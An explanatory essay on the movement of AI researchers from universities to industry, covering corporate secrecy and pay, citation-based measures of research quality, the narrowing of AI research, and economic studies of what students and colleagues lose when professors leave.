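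A result announced on social media can still be open to checking. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, points out that he did so without a preprint. Other mathematicians can still check the counterexample with algebra alone, though it doesn't show them how Anthropic trained the model.

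AI labs probably often publish results but withhold methods. A company has good reason to publish a mathematical discovery because it advertises the model without helping rivals build one. A description of the training data would help rivals and do little to attract customers. A researcher who moves to a lab and works on mathematics may therefore share nearly everything she finds, while a colleague who works on training may share almost nothing.

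Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许悦's newspaper that AI research can speed up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. A university researcher who publishes a more efficient training method, for example, helps everyone who wants to use it, including people with bad intentions.

### Does high pay make companies secretive?

Competition between companies could cause both high pay and secrecy, without either causing the other. Suppose a new training method earns a company $50 million as long as no rival has it. The company would lose that money by publishing the method, and a rival might offer millions to hire someone who knows it. If the company had no rivals, it could publish without losing customers, and nobody would be bidding for its staff.

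Secrecy may also raise pay. Once Google published the transformer paper, any company could use the method without hiring its inventors. If Google had kept it secret, rivals could have learned it only from people who had worked on it, and those people could have asked for far higher pay.

High pay could make companies more secretive. Employees who hold millions of dollars in company shares lose money themselves if a rival learns a valuable secret, so they have a reason to accept strict secrecy rules. High pay also makes it costly to resign over those rules. But companies may not need to pay researchers extra to stop publishing, since many of the doctoral candidates whom Sauermann and Roach surveyed would have given it up without higher pay.

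The timing of the decline in company publishing fits competition better than high pay. Top pay in industry began to climb in the early 2010s, but companies' share of conference papers kept rising until at least 2018. Google declared an internal emergency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and reports of stricter publishing rules at DeepMind followed in 2025. Competition doesn't fully explain the decline, because companies' share of papers had probably started to fall before ChatGPT.

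The companies also restrict information based on its content, not its author's pay. DeepMind's embargo covers strategic topics. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about their models, because the findings could reveal trade secrets. Those evaluators don't receive the companies' salaries or shares, so high pay can't explain why the companies want to restrict them.

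Ahmed's comparison with the drug industry suggests that what companies publish depends on patents as well as on competition and pay. Drug companies also compete fiercely, but patents let them publish a discovery and still profit from it. If AI patents worked as well, AI companies might be able to publish while still competing and paying high salaries.

Akcigit and colleagues have the data to test more directly whether higher pay itself makes researchers less open. They could compare people who moved to similar employers in the same year and check whether those who got the biggest raises cut their publishing the most. Their published results give the average changes in pay and in papers, but not how the two are related.

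About 400 researchers leave universities for companies each year. Halving that number would recover roughly 270 papers a year from each year's group, and higher academic pay could help with this. Companies could recover about 300 by letting the researchers who moved publish twice as much as they do now, but they are unlikely to do so while publishing a method gives it to their rivals.

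## Novelty, influence and range of AI research

If universities kept more of their researchers, a few hundred extra papers a year would reach the public. How much that matters depends on the papers, because one like Google's on the transformer can matter more than hundreds of routine ones. The evidence on influence seems to conflict. After researchers move to companies, their papers become less original and less cited the longer they stay. Yet papers by company teams get more citations than papers by university teams.

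### How to measure the quality of research

Nobody can read and judge hundreds of thousands of papers, so researchers estimate quality from the papers' reference lists and vocabulary.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Count the later papers that cite a paper, often within three or five years | Many people noticed or used the work |
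| Novelty | Check how rarely other papers cite the same pairs of journals or conferences | The work combines ideas from distant places |
| Disruption | Compare later papers that cite only this paper with those that also cite its references | The work replaced what came before |
| Variety of topics | Measure how much the papers in a field differ from one another | The field is exploring many directions |

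Variety is measured across a whole field, while novelty and influence are measured for single papers. Older papers have had more time to be cited, so researchers usually compare papers from the same year, for example by checking which are among the 10% most cited.

To measure novelty, Liang and colleagues looked at every pair of journals or conferences in a paper's reference list and compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur if references were random. A paper's novelty score depends on its most unusual pairs. One of the highest-scoring papers used neural networks and Bayesian statistics, a way of reasoning about uncertainty, to read chest X-rays. But the score is based only on where the cited work appeared, so a paper that introduces a new algorithm and cites only the usual machine learning conferences gets an ordinary score.

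The disruption score of a paper is:

disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 40 cite only the references, the score is (30 − 10) / 80, or 0.25. The score is 1 if all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both.

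A paper can do well on one measure and badly on another. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators at Google described distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a large one. Yue (2023) recounts in *I, Google* that a conference rejected the paper and that researchers at Cornell had developed the idea almost a decade earlier. The paper still had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. It would do less well on disruption, because every later paper that cites both it and the Cornell work lowers its score.

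### How researchers' work changes after they move

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers' work changed after they left universities. Its data, from the open research catalogue OpenAlex, cover 1.7 million AI papers by 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. After moving to industry, researchers tended to produce less novel and less influential work. The longer they stayed, the less cited, novel and disruptive their papers became.

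Following the same people over time rules out lasting differences in talent as an explanation, but a decline after a move to industry doesn't show that the move caused it. Companies often recruit people just after a success, as Miserocchi and colleagues found with accepted conference papers. A researcher whose last paper received 500 citations will probably receive fewer for the next one wherever she works.

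Disruption scores have also been falling across science. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. If the decline is real, many researchers who never left a university would also look less disruptive after ten years.

The decline is in dispute. If a paper's references are missing from the database, later papers can't appear to cite them, so the paper automatically scores 1. Critics argue that such papers create much of the apparent decline. Others reply that the decline remains in the critics' own data. Three of the inventory's five authors published the 2023 paper that made the decline famous, so they are not neutral.

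A fair test therefore compares movers with similar people who stayed. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) did this with older data and found that movers' papers at first gained influence, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in industry. For example, if a researcher's citation rank would have stayed constant at her university, but moving raised it by 10 points and it then fell by one point a year, her papers would be cited less each year. For almost ten years, though, they would still be better cited than if she had stayed.

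### Company teams and university teams

Liang and colleagues compared teams instead of following individuals. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be in the most cited 10%. Some of that advantage comes from company teams being larger and having better-known members. The table shows the study's modeled estimates of how many more citations company and joint teams received within three years than university teams.

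| Team | Before adjustment | After adjusting for team size, experience, year and subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Company only | +30% | +20% |
| Company and university together | +63% | +39% |

Companies also built most of the best-performing models. In a list of notable language and vision models, 25 of the 2022 models came from company teams and two came from university teams.

On average, company papers scored 42% higher on disruption than university papers. The absolute difference may be small, because average disruption scores are often close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.010 to 0.014 would be a 40% increase but a difference of only 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1.

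In 2020 the median novelty score of university papers was 2.8 times that of company papers, and university papers still scored higher after the same adjustments. In many fields, novel papers eventually attract at least as many citations as conventional ones, but in AI the university papers never caught up in citations. Liang and colleagues suggest that the field may move so fast that researchers never return to a paper they missed at first. Another possibility is that novel papers influence the field indirectly, through later papers that are cited instead.

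The novelty and influence of joint academic-industry papers depended on who led them. Those with company researchers as first and last authors were cited most, while those with academics in both positions were more novel. Houssard found that joint teams did best with both their papers and their code, but that the questions they chose were closer to industry's.

Yue tried to find out how much of the companies' advantage comes from hiring better people. At top AI conferences, papers with a company author received an average of 115 citations, and other papers received 38. He then studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, comparing the papers each person wrote with their university team and their company team. Most of the gap disappeared in this comparison, so it mainly reflects which researchers work with companies. Still, the same person's company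 papers received between 12% and 44% more citations, depending on the method.

The benefit of company involvement was largest for the most cited papers. It raised a paper's chance of being among the most cited 5% by 54%, which would take an average paper from 5% to 7.7%. The gain was also larger at companies that published more research, which fits Yue's explanation that the benefit comes from companies' resources.

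However, researchers with both a university job and a company job can choose where to do each project. A researcher with one idea that needs 1,000 chips and another that needs only a whiteboard will take the first to the company. If that idea is also more fashionable, her company papers will attract more citations even if the company adds nothing to them. Someone who leaves the university altogether doesn't have that choice.

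In more recent counts, companies also have great influence with few papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers research on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. Google DeepMind's papers had 69,453 citations, more than those of the top four universities combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had only about 60 papers each when credit is divided among co-authors, but these were also widely cited.

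Universities nevertheless remained the leading source of highly cited AI research in 2025, according to *The New Gravity*, a paper on medicine and AI. They can lead in total because they publish so many more papers. Suppose universities write 7,500 of a year's 10,000 papers, and the other 2,500, which have a company author, are twice as likely to be among the 10% most cited. About 8% of the university papers and 16% of the company papers would reach the top 10%, so universities would have 600 of the 1,000 most cited papers.

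### How both findings can be true

Company teams can outperform university teams even if joining a company makes every researcher's work worse. Suppose a field has 100 university researchers who each write one paper a year. Ten of them average 80 citations a paper and the other 90 average 25, so the field averages 30.5. If a company hires the top ten and their average falls to 50, they still average twice as many citations as the researchers who stayed at universities.

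| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Company average | – | 50 |
| University average | 30.5 | 25 |
| Average of the whole field | 30.5 | 27.5 |

In this example, company papers now have twice as many citations as university papers, although each researcher who moved is doing less influential work and the whole field is worse off. The gap exists partly because the company hired strong researchers and partly because the university lost them. If the company's chips had instead raised the ten researchers' average to 100, the field's average would have risen to 32.5. Company teams would have been ahead in both cases, so comparing them with university teams can't show whether the moves helped science.

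Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for researchers moving between universities and companies, and note that most company researchers trained at universities. Some of the credit for a good company paper therefore belongs to a university. Tracking individual researchers avoids this problem but doesn't show how good company research is overall.

Neither kind of study includes work that companies don't publish, because that work has no citation or novelty score. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

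Work that labs don't publish could bias the results in either direction. Suppose a lab researcher produces a much cheaper training method, a useful dataset and a minor improvement to an old technique. If the lab keeps the training method secret, her published work will look weaker than what she actually did. If the lab leaves out the minor improvement because it isn't worth publishing, its average paper will look better than its average result. Labs that hold back both their most valuable and their least interesting work could make researchers who move to industry appear to decline, while the average company paper still looks better than the average university paper.

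Published papers are a reasonable measure of how much company researchers contribute to open science, although they are a poor measure of how inventive those researchers are. The effect on a university scientist is much the same whether a former colleague has stopped having good ideas or stopped publishing them.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Researchers' moves to companies could also change which subjects people study. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) feared that the field would commit too early to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on large datasets, as car makers once committed to the combustion engine. Once most researchers work on one method and most chips and software are designed for it, alternatives become hard to develop, even if they would have been better in the long run.

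They give several reasons for continuing to study alternatives to the dominant method. If that method turns out to have a serious flaw, people will need another one to switch to. Schools and hospitals may need systems that work with less data, or whose decisions a doctor can understand. New methods also often combine old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching through possible moves.

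Klinger and colleagues used a program to sort a large public collection of AI papers into topics by their words, then measured variety by how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. They found that variety had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than university research and more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning and did less work on other methods, on social and ethical questions, and on uses such as health care.

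Stagnation in the variety of research is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests. Variety also depends on each topic's share of papers, not on the number of people working on that topic. If a topic's share halves while the total number of papers published each year quadruples, the number on that topic still doubles.

Yue's results suggest one way company jobs can narrow research. Dual-affiliated researchers were more likely to work on computer science, engineering and language processing with their company teams than with their university teams, and less likely to work on medicine, biochemistry and physics. Because the same people wrote both sets of papers, differences between researchers' interests can't easily explain the pattern. But deep learning worked so well that university researchers also had good reasons to adopt it, so the field would probably have moved in that direction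 without company pay.

Newer evidence mostly supports the idea that AI research has become more concentrated. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics and found that their spread across topics became more even and then less even, a trend it attributes to deep learning overshadowing other topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured the variety of papers in several sciences by the average distance between the word patterns of pairs of papers. After 2022, variety barely changed in physics and mathematics, while the paper describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

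The same study shows that such a measure can easily mislead. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but much of this narrowing disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because many biomedical papers contain the same standard statements about publishing. Similarly, AI conference papers on quite different topics will look more alike if a study includes their documentation checklists.

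Zhao and colleagues also found that universities became less dominant as a source of knowledge in language processing when the technology changed. University and company papers are becoming more alike, which may help ideas spread but also leaves fewer people working on different ones.

A field can become narrower and more disruptive at the same time. Wu and colleagues list a study that found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, against the general trend. When thousands of researchers switch from their old methods to deep learning, they stop citing the old papers, so the papers that introduced the new methods get high disruption scores. The switch also reduces the number of methods in use. Another study on the list found that AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades.

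### Is science worse off when universities have less influence?

By the early 2020s, companies led AI research on many measures. The share of leading conference papers with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests, the best model came from companies, alone or with universities, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on.

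Science does not necessarily suffer when universities lose influence, and DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2 is a strong example. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) estimates that 218,000 articles use elements of it in their methods. Researchers who build on it submit experimentally determined protein structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, a larger increase than among those who adopted other leading methods. They also study more unusual proteins, though the resulting structures are less sharp.

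AlphaFold 2 was associated with a modest increase in the number of papers, 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Papers that build on it receive 25% to 30% more citations, but so do papers that build on other leading methods. Scientists who adopt a new tool early may also be more ambitious than their colleagues, so AlphaFold probably accounts for only part of these gains.

Many university biologists are better off because DeepMind hired the people who made AlphaFold, gave them computing power, published the method and released its predictions. If DeepMind had kept the program for its own drug research, the same scientists on the same salaries would have produced almost nothing that university biologists could use. AlphaFold also depended on academic work, since DeepMind trained it on protein structures that laboratories around the world had deposited in a public archive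 over several decades.

Companies' best-known work in AI also builds on university research. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, then working at universities, introduced a form of backpropagation, the procedure for adjusting a neural network by working backwards from its errors. It achieved little for decades because computers were too slow and data too scarce. It became central to the field only in the 2010s, helped by graphics chips that companies had designed for video games.

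This delay makes it hard to tell whether science is losing anything. The benefits of a company's resources show up in citations within a few years, as they did with AlphaFold 2. If universities lose people who would have worked on unfashionable ideas, the harm may not appear for 25 years, and nobody will be able to identify the discoveries that were never made.

Suppose 100 university researchers each pursue a different unlikely idea, and each idea has a 1% chance of transforming the field. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If companies hire half of the researchers and put them to work on deep learning, the chance falls to 39%. The field would gain 50 people improving its most successful method, and most measures of quality would probably rise.

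The loss would be much smaller if those 50 people would have worked on deep learning at their universities anyway. University papers are more novel on average, but many are conventional, and the highly cited young researchers whom companies want most may already be working on what companies need. Estimating the loss would require knowing how unusual the ideas of the researchers who left were compared with those of colleagues who stayed, and whether anyone else took up the ideas they left behind.

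## What students and colleagues lose when a professor leaves

Economists study the effects of professors' departures by following the students and colleagues who stay behind, because nobody can count the discoveries the professors would have made at their universities. For AI, the best evidence covers startups that students founded after companies had hired their professors. Older studies cover the students and colleagues of professors whom Nazi Germany dismissed, and the co-authors of eminent life scientists who died.

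### What a professor gives other people

Besides doing research, a professor teaches courses, supervises doctoral students, advises colleagues and puts students in touch with companies. Much of this help is a spillover, meaning that it benefits people who don't pay her for it, such as a startup that hires a graduate she taught well.

A professor who leaves for industry can still give some help. Former colleagues can call her for advice, although she may have promised her new employer not to discuss the most useful things she knows. Her links with companies may even improve. If she moves to Google, for example, she can recommend former students to her coworkers there.

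Supervision is much harder to replace than lectures. Doctoral students need someone who knows which experiments in their narrow subject have already failed, and the department may have only one such person. Advanced students are therefore likely to lose the most when a professor leaves, while colleagues who never worked with the professor are likely to lose little.

### Tracing the professors and the founders

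Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tested whether students founded fewer AI companies after their university lost AI professors. They built their own list of departures from LinkedIn, a website where people post their employment histories:

1. They searched for profiles that mentioned both "professor" and an AI subject, and for 7,650 people who had reviewed papers or served on committees for three large AI conferences. This gave 14,532 profiles.
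2. They kept the 4,086 people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts.
3. They recorded a departure when one of these professors at a North American university took a company job or founded a startup, even if she kept her university post.

The list contains 211 departures of AI professors from 2004 to 2018. 149 professors joined companies and 62 founded startups, and 70 kept a university post. One professor left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211, more than any other company. In a check on four universities, the LinkedIn search had found about 71% of the AI professors, so the true number of departures is probably higher.

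The professors who left also became more prominent. At universities that lost someone, departing professors accounted for about 5% of their AI colleagues' combined citations between 2005 and 2011 and almost 19% in 2018.

To study the effect on students, Gofman and Jin used Crunchbase, a database of startups. They found 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI startups. They compared these founders with 1,531 graduates of the same universities who founded other information technology startups.

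They then calculated the share of each university's AI professors who left each year and averaged it over the years before a student graduated. For someone who graduated in 2016, one average covers 2010 to 2012 and another covers 2013 to 2015. The model is:

ln(1 + number of AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × departure rate + γ × department's rank

The university effect removes lasting advantages, such as Stanford's location in Silicon Valley. The year effect removes changes that all universities share, such as investors' growing interest in AI. β then shows whether universities that lost more professors fell behind the others in producing founders. The economists add one to the number of founders before taking the logarithm because many universities had none in a given year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

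### Fewer startups and less money

Universities produced about 5% fewer AI founders when the departure rate of tenured professors was higher by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). The economists put the standard deviation at 2 percentage points a year, but their summary table gives 1.5 points, which would make the fall about 4%.

The average university in the study had seven AI professors. If one tenured professor leaves within six years, the yearly departure rate is 1/7 ÷ 6, or 2.4%, and the estimate implies that one plus the number of founders falls by about 6%. A university that would otherwise produce one AI founder a year would therefore lose 6% of two, or about one founder every eight years. The effect is small for any one university and matters mainly because so many universities lost professors.

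The effect on funding is larger. AI startups in the sample raised an average of $8.3 million in their early rounds. They raised 20% ($1.66 million) less when the rate of tenured departures four to six years before the founder graduated was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points a year, or roughly one professor out of 28 over three years. It is hard to believe that one departure in 28 usually costs student founders a fifth of their funding. The funding data cover only 276 AI startups, so a few unusually large rounds could strongly influence the result.

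### Why lost knowledge is the likeliest cause

Gofman and Jin found that the number of founders fell only when the departing professors had tenure. Tenured professors have larger laboratories and supervise more doctoral students, while some assistant professors leave because they did not get tenure. The fall was steeper at universities with a top-ten computer science department, where departing professors are more likely to be leaders in their field.

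Deep learning professors made up 91 of the 211 departures, and the fall in founders was concentrated at universities that lost deep learning professors. Deep learning was new and few people could teach it well, so students probably lost technical knowledge. If they had mainly learned leadership or project management from their professors, losing one who worked on an older method should have had a similar effect.

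The effect was clear for founders with a master's degree or a doctorate, but not for those with only a bachelor's degree. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* summarises an earlier draft, which found losses for undergraduates too and the largest losses for doctoral students.

Two findings make it less likely that something else, such as a local recession or a university budget crisis, drove out the professors and discouraged the founders. First, 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university, and departures affected them more than founders who stayed. Second, other information technology startups from the same universities became neither rarer nor poorer after AI professors left, though one would expect both in a general crisis.

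The economists also tested three other explanations:

- **Students may have followed their professors into companies.** In that case, the effect should be strongest for students whom the professor had taught. Instead it was strongest for departures four to six years before graduation. Professors who founded startups and raised a lot of money, which they could have spent on hiring students, did not reduce the number of student founders either.
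- **The best students may have enrolled elsewhere.** Gofman and Jin traced 424 AI doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships early in their studies. Universities that had lost professors attracted about as many of them as before.
- **Students may have lost introductions to investors.** Professors are likeliest to know investors in their own city, yet the startups that stayed there suffered less.

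The argument from timing is weaker for doctoral students. Someone who finished a five- or six-year doctorate in 2016 started in 2010 or 2011, so a professor who left in 2012 had probably already met her and could have hired her later. For students on two-year master's programmes, departures four to six years before graduation did happen before they arrived.

Lost knowledge is still the explanation that fits most of the results, but startups are only one outcome. A graduate who doesn't found a company may do equally valuable work at an existing one, and the economists did not try to measure the net effect on society. The graduates they studied finished by 2018, before ChatGPT and the largest pay offers. Many more people can teach deep learning now than in 2012, so losing one such professor may do less harm today. The scarce knowledge may now be how to train the largest models, which few universities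 have ever been able to teach.

### Doctoral students in Nazi Germany

AI professors choose when to leave, and they may leave departments that are already in decline, which would make the effect of their departure hard to isolate. Waldinger (2010) avoided this problem in *Quality Matters* by studying professors who were forced out. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. These 41 had produced 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations.

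Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Waldinger compared how students' careers changed in departments where faculty quality, measured by professors' average citations, fell by different amounts. His data cover 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics from 1923 to 1938. The table shows how much a one standard deviation improvement in faculty quality helped students.

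| Outcome for doctoral students | All students | Gain from better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11 | +6 |

Each gain is more than half the average, so a student whose department lost its best people could be much less likely to have an academic career. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that students of highly cited supervisors suffered most.

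The German departments lost more than AI departments usually do. Nearly all the dismissed professors emigrated, and they could hardly go on supervising from abroad. Their posts also stayed empty for years, partly because the state would not pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary. In Gofman and Jin's data, by contrast, a third of the AI professors kept a university post, and computing departments today fill most vacancies. But a professor on leave can keep a post from being filled, much as those pensions did, and a department that loses its leading group in one subject could lose as much in that subject as the German departments did.

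### Colleagues and co-authors

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the same dismissals to test whether the remaining professors in physics, chemistry and mathematics became less productive when they had fewer good local colleagues to talk to. He found no effect, even when the scientists who left were very good.

The departments still produced less. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing 10% of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their skills, reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

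When a professor leaves, a department can produce less even if everyone who stays works as well as before. Suppose one of its ten scientists writes four papers a year and the others write one each. If the most productive scientist leaves, the department's output falls from 13 papers a year to nine. Replacing her with an ordinary scientist raises it only to ten.

The comparison with the bombing of German universities is little help in deciding whether an AI department should spend its money on salaries or computing power. It suggests that people matter more than equipment in the long run, but German universities could replace what the bombs destroyed, and no university can buy as many chips as a frontier lab.

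Sharing a subject with a colleague may matter more than sharing a building. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly and 5,267 medical school researchers who had written papers with them. After a scientist's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal standing, fell by 5% to 8%. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and their output did not recover.

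Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most. The star's influence over research grants made no clear difference, so the economists concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, not a patron. Only about 12% of the co-authors worked in the same place as the star, which may help explain why Waldinger found no effect among people in the same department.

Each star who died had 47 co-authors on average, and the co-authors' combined loss in output was about what two to four of them would normally produce. A professor who joins Anthropic can still discuss public research and write joint papers, so her co-authors may lose less than if she had died. But she can also recruit them to the company, as Uber recruited whole teams from Carnegie Mellon.

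Recent work on the life sciences contradicts Waldinger's result for colleagues. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) compared the same scientists' output before and after they changed institutions. They attribute 50% to 60% of a scientist's output to the institution, and two thirds of that, or 33% to 40% of the total, to the presence of star scientists.

If that applied to AI, losing a department's stars would do far more damage than the German evidence suggests. But institutions that attract stars usually also have better equipment, more money and stronger students, so the stars' own influence is hard to isolate. Still, mathematicians in the 1930s needed less from their colleagues than biologists do today, because biology now depends on shared laboratories. AI research is more like modern biology in this respect, so the German result probably understates what AI professors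 lose when a colleague leaves.

### Room for newcomers

A departure can also help people who never worked with the professor. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, comparing 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about nine and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97, so the subfield would grow slightly.

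Most of the new papers came from outsiders who had done little work in the subfield before. These papers drew on newer research, rarely built on the star's work, and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government grants and only three had edited journals. Instead, outsiders seem to have avoided competing with a famous scientist. More of them came in after the most eminent stars died, and perhaps fewer where the star's collaborators formed a close group.

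These results suggest that a leading AI professor's departure could open her subject to people with different ideas, though her own university might not benefit, because the newcomers could work anywhere. A professor who joins Google also remains in the subject, and with thousands of chips she may discourage outsiders more than she did at the university, unless she stops publishing. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Life scientists work in many small, fairly independent subfields, whereas a large part of AI research now concerns one kind of model.

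Newcomers also need jobs from which to enter a subject. A vacant professorship gives a young researcher an opportunity if the university fills it.

### Teaching capacity in 2025 and 2026

Judging by the Computing Research Association's hiring figures, most computing departments can replace the people they lose. In 2025, about one in ten searches for assistant professors failed because candidates turned down offers, assuming that refusals explain the same share of failed searches at that level as they do overall.

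Falling student numbers also ease the pressure on teaching. Suppose a department of 20 professors loses one to a company and leaves the post empty. If new enrolments in computer science stay as low as they were in 2025 for several years, each remaining professor will eventually have about 8% fewer undergraduates than before, and fewer doctoral students too.

Averages like these hide shortages in particular subjects. Suppose two of the 20 professors work on language models, and each supervises six doctoral students. If one leaves, the other must take on up to six more students, or some of them must change topic. The other 18 professors work on different subjects, so they can't help much even though they have fewer students than before. Having to change supervisor may be the most direct harm a departure causes, but counts of professors and students don't show how many students this has happened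 to.

The German evidence also suggests that who supervises doctoral students matters more than how many students each professor has. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger concluded that doctoral students do well in large groups. When one of two strong professors leaves, a department might therefore do better to move the students to the remaining one than to spread them among professors who know less about their subject. That works only while the remaining professor stays, and she is likely to have offers too.

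### Do students gain from high pay?

In 2019 Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon, asked in an article that Gofman and Jin quote, "who will train the next generation of innovators in artificial intelligence?" An optimist could answer that high industry pay makes up for the professors it draws away, because it attracts more students to AI, some of whom become professors, and because professors who have moved to companies help their former students find good jobs.

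The recent growth in computing and AI doctorates is some evidence for the first part of this answer. Gofman and Jin's fellowship data also suggest that able students did not avoid universities that had lost professors. Some may even have preferred these universities because they hoped the professors' new employers would hire them.

New doctoral enrolments fell in the same year that Meta made its record offers, so high pay at the top is not enough to keep enrolments growing. The fall doesn't show that high pay puts students off, because changes in visa policy and the job market may explain much of it. High pay can draw students away before they finish, as with the Chicago student who left a doctorate for ByteDance.

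More students also need more supervisors. A professor who has five doctoral students, each of whom takes five years, trains one new researcher a year, or 20 over two decades. If a company hires her and the university leaves her post empty, the field may eventually lose those 20 researchers. Hiring an equally good successor would prevent that loss. The students whom high pay attracts will therefore make up for the loss of professors only if universities fill the vacant posts with people who can teach them.

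Former professors probably help some students find jobs. A professor at a frontier lab knows which of her old students are good, and her new employer has reason to trust her judgement. Gofman and Jin tested only whether such hiring explains why fewer students founded startups, not whether students ended up with better jobs. A graduate who joins a lab on $500,000 a year may be much better off than if she had founded a startup that failed.

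When a professor who has moved to Google helps a former student get a job there, other people may lose out, such as the employees and customers of a startup that the student would otherwise have made a success. Part of the student's gain may also be another graduate's loss. If Google would have hired ten graduates in the subject that year anyway, the professor's recommendation only changes which ten, and an equally good student from a university with no former professors at Google may miss out.
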